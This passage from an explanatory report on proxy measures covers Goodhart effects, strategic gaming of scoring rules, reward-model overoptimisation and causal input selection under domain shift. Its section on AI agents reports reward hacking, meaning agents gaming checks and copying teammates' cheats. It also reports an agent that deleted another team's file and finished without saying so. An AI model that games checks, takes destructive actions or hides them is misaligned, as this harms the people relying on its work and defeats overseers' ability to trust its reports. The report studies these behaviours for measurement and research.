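| Causal | The proxy does not cause the goal, so raising one leaves the other where it was | High earners in Kenya make more phone calls, but making more calls does not raise anyone's income |
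| Adversarial | Someone with different aims manipulates the proxy | Manipulated eligibility scores for social programmes in Colombia |

### Selection by a noisy score

Suppose an employer scores 1,000 candidates, and each score is the sum of the candidate's quality and an independent error. Quality and error are both normally distributed with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest score will be about 4.6 on average, but only about 2.3 of that is quality, and the rest is error. If the employer could observe quality directly, the best candidate would have a quality of about 3.2 on average.

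The score splits in half because quality and error vary equally. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general formula. If both parts are normal and average zero, the expected quality of a candidate with score s is

s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

The employer would not expect this from validation data. Across all candidates, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71, but among the top 1% by score it is only 0.30, because candidates with similar scores differ mainly in luck. Quality still rises with more selection, though the gap between score and quality keeps growing. The best of a million candidates would score about 6.9 and have a quality of about 3.4.

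*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat, since Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a score. In the example, the employer should halve every score. Halving them corrects her estimate of the winner, but the same candidate still wins. To choose better, she needs a more accurate score, or at least to know whose scores are less reliable.

The reassuring result depends on the errors being normally distributed. Suppose that one candidate in 100 also gets ten extra points through a data-entry mistake. Among 1,000 candidates, about ten will get the extra points, and the winner will almost certainly be one of them. The top score rises to about 12, but the winner's expected quality drops from 2.3 to about 1.1, because the employer is in effect choosing from only ten candidates.

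The problem gets worse if the errors have no typical size. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses errors that follow a power law, under which enormous values are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. If the error has a thicker tail than the goal, score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. A moderately high score is good evidence of quality, but an extremely high one is more likely to come from a huge error, so expected quality falls back towards the average. An employer using such a score should distrust the highest scorers. A builder can check for this problem by measuring the real goal for some of the highest-scoring cases, since a random test sample will include very few of them.

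### Health cost as a proxy for health need

The error in a proxy can also be systematic. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The programme was meant for patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with patients' medical records at a large academic hospital.

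The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But at the score that qualified patients for automatic consideration for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients (4.8 against 3.8). Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. Choosing patients by predicted cost therefore favoured those with more access to care. The researchers calculated that giving equally sick patients the same chance of selection would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

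The fault was in the choice of outcome, and nobody had gamed the algorithm. Testing it against its own target would have found little wrong. A readable version would not have made the problem obvious either, because race was not an input and the inputs were sensible predictors of cost. The problem showed up when the researchers compared the scores with a second measure of need.

Changing the target helped. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the researchers trained a model to predict costs, and 26.7% when they trained one to predict the number of active chronic conditions. That number is also a proxy, since a doctor has to diagnose the conditions, but it is closer to what the programme was for.

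### When applicants respond to the rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) models gaming as a two-move game. The builder publishes a rule, and each applicant then changes her inputs if the benefit exceeds the cost. The builder must choose the rule that classifies applicants best after they respond.

Suppose a lender wants to accept applicants whose honest score is at least 60. A loan is worth $100 to each applicant, and faking a point costs $10, so applicants will fake up to ten points. If the lender sets the cutoff at 60, everyone with an honest score of 50 or more gets a loan. If the lender sets it at 70, exactly the applicants the lender wants get loans, but those with honest scores between 60 and 70 have to fake points to qualify.

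This remedy fails when some people find faking easier than others. If half of the applicants can fake a point for $5, they will fake up to 20 points. A bar of 70 then admits anyone in this group whose honest score is at least 50. A bar of 80 raises that minimum to 60, but it also raises the minimum for everyone else to 70. No single bar is right for both groups, because an applicant who scores 75 could have an honest score of 65 or 55. In general, finding a near-optimal rule is computationally intractable, but Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for certain kinds of cost.

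Some responses are welcome, as when a student studies to raise an exam score and also learns something. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, prove that any procedure for designing incentives that encourage improvement and discourage gaming must also solve a causal inference problem, which means working out what causes what.

Suppose borrowers with savings accounts repay more often. Savings may carry people through a bad month, or people with steady jobs may both save and repay, with the savings making no difference. The lender's records could look the same either way. Rewarding applicants for saving would improve repayment in the first case, but in the second it would only make savings a worse predictor of repayment. A lender therefore can't reliably tell whether the reward would work without knowing whether saving helps people repay,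 which its records alone may not show.

This is a strong argument for causal knowledge, but it applies to a builder who wants to change people's outcomes. A builder who only wants accurate predictions can use an input with no causal effect on the outcome, as long as it is hard to fake. To know how hard, she has to find out how people respond to a reward, which is a narrower causal question that she can answer by experiment.

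### The Kenyan field experiment

Many people in Kenya borrow through apps that use applicants' phone behaviour to decide whether to lend to them. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) built a similar app, and 1,557 people around Nairobi installed it. The app recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, and the researchers surveyed participants to learn their true characteristics. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so they gave cash rewards instead.

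In the first of the study's three stages, participants had no reason to change how they used their phones. The researchers then paid randomly chosen participants for single behaviours, such as three shillings for each text sent, to find out how easily people could change each one. Finally, they offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) a week to participants whom the app classified as high earners, as intelligent or as active phone users. They told some participants only what the app was meant to predict, and showed others the rule it used, with a calculator for working out their earnings.

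Their model of gaming assumes that a rule pays β cents for each unit of a behaviour, and that moving the behaviour from its natural level x₀ to x costs the person ½c(x − x₀)². She therefore earns most by moving it by β/c. Ordinary training chooses the weights that best predict the outcome from x₀. Their "strategy-robust" method chooses the weights that best predict it from x₀ + β/c, the level people will move to once the rule is in force. People at the 90th percentile found gaming 2.5 times as easy as those at the 10th, so the rule cannot correct for gaming by subtracting the same shift from everyone.

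The estimated costs of changing behaviour differed widely from one behaviour to another. An online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) lists 64 of these costs. A reward of one cent per text would lead a typical person to send about 29 more texts a week, whereas one cent per call would lead to only two more calls. Incoming calls were even harder to change. The standard rule for guessing income added 0.63 cents for each outgoing call, subtracted 0.40 cents for each text sent and added a little for each text received. The strategy-robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, cut the weight on sent texts to about a quarter of its original size, and replaced texts received with evening texts.

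The table gives the typical error in dollars (root mean squared error) across all three targets. Payments averaged about $3.

| | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Reward, rule secret | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Reward, rule disclosed | 4.93 | 4.31 |

The standard rule did slightly better on the ordinary data in the top row, so a builder who chose by test score would have picked it. It did clearly worse once participants could see the rule. A later version of the study, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), estimates that disclosure reduced the standard rule's performance by 23% and the strategy-robust rule's by 9.3%, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points.

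The direction of the result is convincing, but the experiment was modest. The bottom row is based on 252 weekly observations for the standard rule and 216 for the other. Phone use also predicted income poorly, with a three-input rule explaining only about 2% of the variation between people. The study shows that disclosure makes errors larger and that anticipating gaming limits the damage, but not how large either effect would be for a lender with a more accurate model and more money at stake.

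Lenders more often keep their rules secret and retrain when performance slips. Björkegren and colleagues chose a simulation to show how this can go wrong. The standard rule's average squared error was 0.27 on honest behaviour and 3,961 once people responded to the rule. Retraining on the manipulated data cut the error to 626, a second round cut it to 8.4, and after a thousand rounds it was 1.96. The strategy-robust rule had an error of 1.94 on manipulated behaviour without any retraining, but 9.2 on honest behaviour. When each retraining used only the latest data, the standard rule never settled. It alternated between a high and a low weight on the easily faked input, because that input looked informative whenever people had stopped faking it.

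### Language models that optimise a reward

Language models also learn to exploit proxies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Gao and colleagues measured how far this optimisation can go before it makes results worse. Since human judgments are expensive, they treated one large reward model as the true standard and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. As they optimised harder, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

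For choosing the best of n answers, the true score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β, and any further optimisation makes the answers worse. The researchers fitted this curve to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did hardly better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect as stopping early.

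If the errors were normal and independent, true quality would keep rising with the score, so such errors can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have a different distribution or that another mechanism is involved. Extremal Goodhart is a plausible one. If longer answers are usually better in the training comparisons, a reward model may learn to reward length itself, and optimisation will then produce answers longer than any in its training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve for methods that train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It also found that models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length, and that correcting for length did not prevent the decline.

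These experiments used models that are now old, but newer work supports the main finding. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their theoretical model, the attainable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Beyond the point where K matches log M, further optimisation has no more information to draw on and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Extra data help, but slowly. While data are the limit, doubling the gain means raising M to the fourth power, so 1,000 comparisons would have to become a trillion.

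Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter judge as the true standard and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve explained 95–99% of the variation in the best attainable score. But for the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the experiments are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues also note that the problem resembles choosing among normally distributed candidates using noisy comparisons, which is close to the employer's situation.

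### How often AI agents cheat

A program often checks the work of an AI agent that carries out a task over many steps, and the check is then the proxy. Exploiting the check is called reward hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for its GPT-6.2 Sol, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the rate was 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and that OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and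 finished without reporting it.

So capable agents don't inevitably cheat often, but a low rate on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate in another setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, with no example to copy. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. The effect carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not.

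Measured rates can also be too low. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute describes using a language model to check agents' reasoning and actions for rule-breaking. The institute treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model can miss cases.

### Who gets to see the model

A builder who can read a rule knows which inputs it depends on and can ask what it would cost someone to change each one. She may not need a field experiment to estimate these costs. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The costs implied by their answers were too low but had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured ones. The 2026 appendix also describes an income rule built from costs estimated by survey. Using their model, Björkegren and colleagues estimated that this rule would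 have an error of $3.64 if disclosed, compared with $3.88 for the standard rule and $3.59 for one using the measured costs. For intelligence, the rules all performed about equally well.

Applicants can use the same information. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of Colombia by Camacho and Conover, which found that after local officials learned the eligibility rule for social programmes, there was manipulation worth 7% of the national health and social security budget. In the Kenyan experiment, the income rule rewarded making more calls and sending fewer texts. Participants who had seen the rule tended to shift in that direction, while those who didn't know it tended to do the opposite, though both shifts were within the margin of error.

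A builder can inspect a readable model without publishing it to people who would game it. But the law may require disclosure, and rules can leak. A lender who relies on secrecy may not notice a leak until loans go bad. It is therefore safer to choose inputs that would still predict well after disclosure, even for a rule that is meant to stay secret.

Hiding the rule gives much less protection against an opponent who can try many times and see the score each time. The reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments were opaque neural networks, but the optimiser only had to generate answers and keep what scored well. A loan applicant who gets one decision a year can't do that, but a fraud ring with thousands of accounts might be able to.

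Readability did not protect the standard rule in Kenya either. It had only three inputs and visible weights, including a large one on texting, which people could easily change. The better rule came from measuring how people responded to rewards. A readable model makes that information easier to use, because the builder can see which inputs to test for ease of manipulation and which weights to reduce.

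## Choosing between causal inputs and all inputs that predict

After choosing a target, a builder has to choose the inputs. Ordinary training uses any input that predicts the outcome in the training data, whether it causes the outcome, results from it, or only shares a cause with it. Many researchers have argued that a model restricted to causes should perform better in a new hospital, state or year. The theory is sound under its assumptions, but in a large test on real tabular data, models restricted to causes did worse in new places than models that used all the available inputs.

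### The argument for causal inputs

*Gears vs Behavior*, an essay by John Wentworth, gives the example of a sealed gearbox with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. A model fitted to hundreds of thousands of rotations can predict the wheel's rotation from the crank's almost perfectly. But the model may fail if someone attaches a motor that turns the crank faster than any person did, or flips a switch that disconnects the gears. Anyone who can see the gears can predict what will happen in both cases.

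Wentworth's example is the Phillips curve, a negative correlation between inflation and unemployment that appeared in almost a century of data. When central banks pursued more inflation, people came to expect it and changed their behaviour, and in the 1970s inflation and unemployment were both high for several years. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had used simple models of how individuals form expectations to predict that the correlation would break down. Wentworth adds that a model that leaves out a system's internal mechanism can still predict very well if data are abundant and nothing about the system changes.

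Statisticians make the idea precise by assuming that a fixed mechanism produces the outcome from its direct causes plus random noise. An intervention changes some of the inputs from outside and leaves that mechanism alone. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out the guarantee that follows. If θ stands for a predictor's coefficients, the causal coefficients are those with the smallest worst-case error:

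θ(causal) = argmin over θ of max over Q of E_Q[loss(Y, f_θ(X))],

where Q ranges over every population that interventions on the inputs could produce. In a linear model, the reason is simple. If a predictor gives weight to an effect of the outcome, an intervention can push that effect far enough to make the error as large as one likes. The causal predictor's error is only the noise, which interventions on the inputs don't touch.

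The guarantee requires that the inputs include every direct cause of the outcome and that the outcome's mechanism stay the same in the new domain, so that only the inputs change. Even then, it covers only the worst case, and another predictor may do much better where the builder will use the model.

### An example with two inputs

Suppose one input causes the outcome, Y = X₁ + e, and the outcome causes a second input, X₂ = Y + u. The variables X₁, e and u are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Predicting Y from X₁ alone leaves the error e, so the average squared error is 1.

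With both inputs, the builder can subtract X₁ from X₂ to get e + u. Since e and u have the same variance, half of this difference is the best estimate of e, and the best prediction is X₁ + (X₂ − X₁)/2 = (X₁ + X₂)/2. Its error is (e − u)/2, which has a mean square of 0.5.

Suppose that a new laboratory's instrument adds a constant a to every reading of X₂. The prediction rises by a/2, and the average squared error becomes 0.5 + a²/4. The causal predictor is better only if a exceeds √2, about 1.4, or 0.8 standard deviations of X₂ in the training data. The table shows two other possible changes.

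| Change in the new population | Error using X₁ | Error using X₁ and X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 |
| X₁ shifts by a | 1 | 0.5 |
| X₂ shifts by a, with Y unchanged | 1 | 0.5 + a²/4 |
| Y shifts by a, with X₁ unchanged | 1 + a² | 0.5 + a²/4 |

The bottom row breaks the theory's assumptions, but it describes a common situation, in which another, unmeasured cause of Y is more prevalent in the new place. The causal predictor cannot adjust for this change. X₂ rises along with Y, so the predictor that uses both inputs corrects for half of the shift, and its error grows only a quarter as fast. Using an effect of the outcome as an input can therefore make a model more stable when important causes are missing from the data.

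Even when some inputs shift, a cause isn't always a better predictor than an effect. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) constructs an outcome with ten observed causes and some hidden noise. A predictor that uses only the ten causes is wrong 20% of the time in both training domains and in the new one. Adding an input that shares the outcome's hidden noise cuts the error to 1% and 4% in the training domains but raises it to 49% in the new one, because the mechanism behind that input has changed. A predictor that uses only an effect of the outcome has errors of 3% and 5% in the training domains and 4% in the new one, because the mechanism that produces the effect is the same in all three. The clinical sign in the scanner example was a reliable effect of this kind. So a builder needs to know whether the mechanism that links an input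 to the outcome will change, and knowing that the input is a cause isn't enough to tell.

Knowing which mechanisms might change does require causal knowledge. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that knows how its environment has shifted and adapts its decisions. They prove that if the agent's decisions are close to optimal across a large enough set of shifts, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from those decisions. So an agent can't do well under all those shifts without learning causal relations in some form. The theorem doesn't imply that the agent should ignore effects, since an agent that knew how X₂ arises could use it until the instrument changed, and then subtract *a*.

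### Learning from several domains which inputs are stable

Builders seldom know the causal relations in advance, so researchers have tried to learn them by comparing domains. The standard method is invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen published in 2016. As Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, the analyst tests whether each subset of the inputs, including the empty one, has the same relation to the outcome in every training domain. She then returns the inputs that appear in all the subsets that pass. Under certain conditions, those inputs are all direct causes of the outcome.

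In the two-input example, suppose X₁ has a different average in each of two training domains. The subsets {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} pass. The subset {X₂} fails because Y is higher for a given X₂ in the domain where X₁ is higher, and the empty subset fails because the average of Y differs between the domains. X₁ is the only input in both passing subsets, so the method correctly returns X₁.

But if the two domains differ only in the instrument that measures X₂, the distribution of Y is the same in both, so the empty subset passes and the method returns nothing. Kostin and colleagues note that this often happens in practice, either because the domains are too similar or because a hidden factor influences both the inputs and the outcome. They also show that if an outcome has two causes and only one varied between the training domains, the method returns only that one, and the resulting model fails when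 the other cause shifts. The number of subsets is another obstacle, since 20 inputs have more than a million.

Selecting inputs makes little sense for images, since no single pixel is a cause of the label. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation for such data in 2019. A network turns the raw inputs into features, and a final step turns the features into a prediction. The method looks for features on which the same final step is optimal in every training domain. In practice it minimises

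Σ over domains d of [error(d) + λ · slope(d)²],

where slope(d) is how fast the error in domain d would change if all of the model's outputs were scaled up slightly, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model relies moderately on the scanner mark. At a hospital where the mark agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of cases, scaling up its outputs would reduce the error, and at one where the mark is uninformative it would increase the error. Both slopes add to the penalty, which pushes the network towards features that deserve the same weight at both hospitals.

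Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) showed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that the method often fails. In their linear setting, it needs more training domains than independent shortcut features to succeed. Otherwise, some combination of the shortcuts can look equally reliable in every training domain and predict better than the causal features. For nonlinear models, they showed that a solution can look almost perfectly invariant in training and still behave like an ordinary model on data that differ enough from the training domains.

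*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) gives a related explanation of why methods designed for new domains often fail to beat ordinary training. The guarantees for invariant prediction assume that the training domains together cover every combination of causal and shortcut features, which nobody can check with only a few domains. Enforcing invariance can also make a network discard information it needs, so that it is no longer optimal even in the training domains. The paper reports that averaging several trained models has improved on ordinary training much more reliably.

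### A compromise between the two predictors

Anchor regression doesn't force the builder to choose between keeping an unstable input and dropping it. As Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, it minimises

Σ over domains d of [Σ (y − ŷ)² + (γ − 1) · n(d) · m(d)²],

where ŷ is the prediction, n(d) is the number of records in domain d and m(d) is the average of y − ŷ there. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary training. A larger γ penalises a model more for predicting systematically too high in some domains and too low in others.

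Suppose the two-input example has two equally large training domains, one where X₂ reads 1 too high and one where it reads 1 too low. Then the best predictor of the form (1 − w)X₁ + wX₂ has w = 1/(2 + γ). The table shows its squared error in a new domain for different shifts of X₂.

| Predictor | Weight on X₂ | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted without any shift | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 4.50 |
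| Ordinary training on both domains | 1/3 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 4 | 1/6 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| Causal | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ordinary training already relies less on X₂ if X₂ was unreliable in the training data. For linear models, anchor regression minimises the worst error over shifts in the same directions as those between the training domains, up to a size determined by γ. With γ = 4, it gives the best possible weights for a shift twice as large as those in training. If X₂ never shifted in training, anchor regression can't protect against a later shift in it.

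Londschien and colleagues tested anchor regression, and a version built from decision trees, on 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases in the United States, Europe and China. One task was to predict levels of creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. With a suitable γ, the tree version reduced the squared error by about 1% in four of the databases and by about 3% in the one least like the others, from a Chinese children's hospital. These gains are small, but in one American database, a model trained only on local patients would have needed about twice as many patients to match the anchor version as to match the ordinarily trained model.

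The improvement varied across databases and tasks, and choosing γ was difficult. The usual approach is to leave out each training database in turn and keep the γ that gives the best predictions on the databases left out. This typically gave a value between 1 and 4, which was too small for the databases that differed most. To choose a better value, the builder would have to know roughly how unusual the new hospital is before seeing its data.

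### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested the simplest form of the causal advice, which is to use expert knowledge to identify the causes and drop all other inputs. They used 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with a dataset that came with natural domains. They trained about 42,000 models and chose the best by accuracy in the training domains.

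They sorted the inputs using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They counted an input as causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the reverse is hard to argue. A wider "arguably causal" group added inputs that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome might also affect them. For diabetes, the causal inputs were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The wider group added inputs such as obesity, diet and exercise, because diabetes also changes how people live. They labelled an input anti-causal if the outcome clearly affects the input instead. For diabetes, this group included high blood pressure, heart disease and health insurance.

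In all 16 tasks, models with all the inputs were the most accurate in both the training domains and the new ones, within the margins of error. Models with the arguably causal inputs came next, and those with the strictly causal inputs came last. In seven tasks, the models with all the inputs also lost significantly less accuracy in the new domains than the causal models did. The causal models lost less only in predicting hospital deaths, because they predicted the more common outcome for every patient.

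In the five tasks with anti-causal inputs, those inputs alone predicted no better than always guessing the more common outcome, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding them to the causal inputs improved accuracy in the new domain in all five. As the two-input example shows, this can happen because X₂ is most useful in combination with X₁ and also reflects changes in unmeasured causes.

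Automated methods did not make the causal approach work better. Nastl and Hardt ran invariant risk minimisation and four related methods on the eight tasks that had enough training domains, and none beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal inputs. Invariant causal prediction returned any inputs in only one of six tasks. Another causal discovery algorithm did so in four of 14. In one of those four, it listed the number of weeks a person had worked as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly a result.

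The result is less damaging to the theory than it first appears, because many of the causal sets were tiny:

| Task | All inputs | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 |
| Hospital readmission | 46 | 42 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Length of stay in intensive care | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

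Five inputs can't contain most of what determines whether a patient in intensive care survives. In seven of the 16 tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the more common outcome. The accuracy of such a model changes only when that outcome becomes more or less common, so a drop in its accuracy in a new domain is not evidence about whether causal relations are stable. In some tasks, the wider sets are too similar to the full set. The arguably causal set for sepsis leaves out only one of 40 inputs, so it could hardly perform very differently.

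Tasks such as predicting income, voting and diabetes are better comparisons, where the wider set keeps about two thirds of the inputs. Dropping the rest did not help in those tasks either. Nastl and Hardt also repeated the analysis with single inputs removed or added, in case they had misclassified one, and tried 500 random subsets of inputs per task. Almost nothing beat the full set. The exception was predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly, where models did better in new schools without the input for the skill being tested. That input is clearly a cause, so the exception doesn't favour causal selection either.

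Nastl and Hardt conclude that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in data like these, though they do not dispute the theory itself. One reason is that causal effects differ between places. They cite research in which smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California. They also point out that under covariate shift alone, the best classifier for one domain is the best for all, which is a reason to use every input. But most large losses in tabular data involve concept shift. Missing causes explain those losses better, and they are also a reason to keep inputs that carry information about what is missing.

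The study is strong evidence that someone building a model from ordinary survey or hospital records shouldn't drop inputs merely because they aren't causes. The evidence is much weaker when the builder has measured most of the causes and expects a particular input to change a lot.

### Tests in which the shortcut never reverses

One reply is that the usual tests are too easy. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that most benchmarks for new domains contain no shift that would hurt the performance of a model that uses shortcuts. In the two-input example, if a benchmark never shifts X₂ by more than 1.4, the predictor that uses both inputs will always do better, but the result doesn't show which predictor would do better under larger shifts.

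The latest version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives conditions under which a test reveals reliance on shortcuts. When they hold, models that score higher on familiar data no longer also score higher on new data. In most of the leading datasets examined, the two scores still rise together. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), these datasets included several from DomainBed, a widely used collection of such tests. A related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes the kind of shift needed to reveal reliance on shortcuts, in which the non-causal correlations reverse or become much weaker.

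*Spawrious* (2023) notes that the test images in one satellite-image benchmark are several years newer than the training images, but that the benchmark does not reverse the misleading correlations seen in training.

Ordinary training fails badly when researchers reverse a shortcut. In a standard artificial test, researchers colour handwritten digits so that the colour predicts the label in most domains and the opposite label in one. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods were accurate in the domains where the colour helped and poor in the reversed one. Adding a training domain with a slightly weaker version of the same colour pattern did not solve the problem. When the researchers instead added a training domain with the pattern reversed, accuracy in the worst domain came much closer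 to the typical accuracy.

Methods designed to ignore shortcuts don't do well in these conditions either. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial shortcuts to medical data and reversed them in the test data. These methods beat ordinary training significantly only when the shortcut was extremely strong and ordinary training did worse than chance. Even then, they were far less accurate than an ordinary model trained on data without the shortcut. Removing a known shortcut from the data therefore works better than relying on a training method to ignore it.

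Averages can also hide failures on part of the new data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for groups of new cases on which the models that were better on familiar data did worse. They report finding coherent groups of this kind, some containing more than half of the test set. Because they searched for exactly this pattern, the result shows that such groups exist but not how often they would occur when a model is in use.

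This criticism weakens any claim that ordinary training is safe because it wins on benchmarks, but it doesn't show that causal selection would have won on harder benchmarks. The work is mainly about images, with some text, whereas Nastl and Hardt used tabular data from real hospitals, states and survey groups. If shortcuts seldom reverse when a model moves between such settings, using all the inputs is the right choice for the many builders who face those moves. Nastl and Hardt argue that supporters of causal methods now have to supply real datasets on which the methods succeed, and suggest two candidates from earlier research: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital and predicting deaths in hospital after a change of records system.

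### What a few new labels can settle

The builder can often get a few labelled cases from the new place. She can then compare models with and without an input on those cases, instead of guessing how far the input will shift. Kostin and colleagues ask when causal knowledge still helps a builder who has such cases.

Their main example resembles the one above, but with two causes and two symptoms of skin cancer. In the new population, the causes and one symptom shift by an amount t, while the other symptom arises in the same way as before. A model with only the causes has a squared error of 1 at any t, and adding the stable symptom cuts this to 0.5. A model with all four inputs has an error of 1/3 + t²/9, which is the lowest of the three until t reaches about 1.2. For larger shifts, the model with the causes and the stable symptom is best, so the model with only the causes is never the best.

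The builder may not know which symptom is stable, so Kostin and colleagues start with a list of candidate input sets.

1. Train one model on the old data for each candidate set.
2. Train another model on half of the new labels alone, and reject every candidate that disagrees with it too much. If none survive, use the model trained on the new labels.
3. Use the other half of the new labels to combine the remaining candidates into a blend, reject those that are too far from the blend, and repeat until nothing changes.

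They prove that this works if the new labels number at least about

log(k) / Δ,

where k is the number of candidates that survive step 2 and Δ is how much worse the bad candidates are than the good ones in the new domain. The result also needs plenty of old data and a minimum number of new labels that grows with the number of inputs. But that minimum doesn't depend on how accurate the final model has to be. Learning from the new labels alone requires ten times as many of them to get ten times closer to the best possible error. If one of the candidates is already very accurate, a small sample is enough to find it.

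They also prove that with two candidates and fewer than about 1/Δ new labels, no method can reliably benefit from having the better candidate on its list. Large shifts make Δ large, so they are the easiest to handle. In simulations of the skin-cancer example with a medium shift, four new labels were too few, and longer lists of candidates gave worse results. Eight labels were much better. With a large shift, even a list of all 16 possible input sets, which requires no causal knowledge, led to the right model.

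Causal knowledge therefore helps most when a shift is big enough to matter but too small to identify from the available labels. It shortens the list of candidate input sets, so fewer labels are needed. These theorems cover linear regression. The study's real data came from a laboratory light tunnel and from measurements of gene activity. In the gene data, invariant causal prediction accepted none of the input sets, so the researchers had to start from all 512.

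In the intensive-care study, Londschien and colleagues asked how many local patients a hospital would need before a model trained only on them matched one trained on data from elsewhere. For most of the large adult databases, the answer was between about 1,500 and 15,000, and the outside data added nothing after roughly 10,000 to 50,000. For two of the tasks at the Chinese children's hospital, only about 100 local patients were needed to match the outside model. With an intermediate number of local patients, the best approach was to keep the outside model's structure and adjust it to the local patients, which is usually more useful than trying to make the outside model robust to everything.

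### Causal confusion in large networks

Language models and other large networks first learn by predicting a huge, fixed collection of text or images. The variety of this data isn't enough to cancel out shortcuts if the inputs don't reveal what makes their relation to the target differ between domains.

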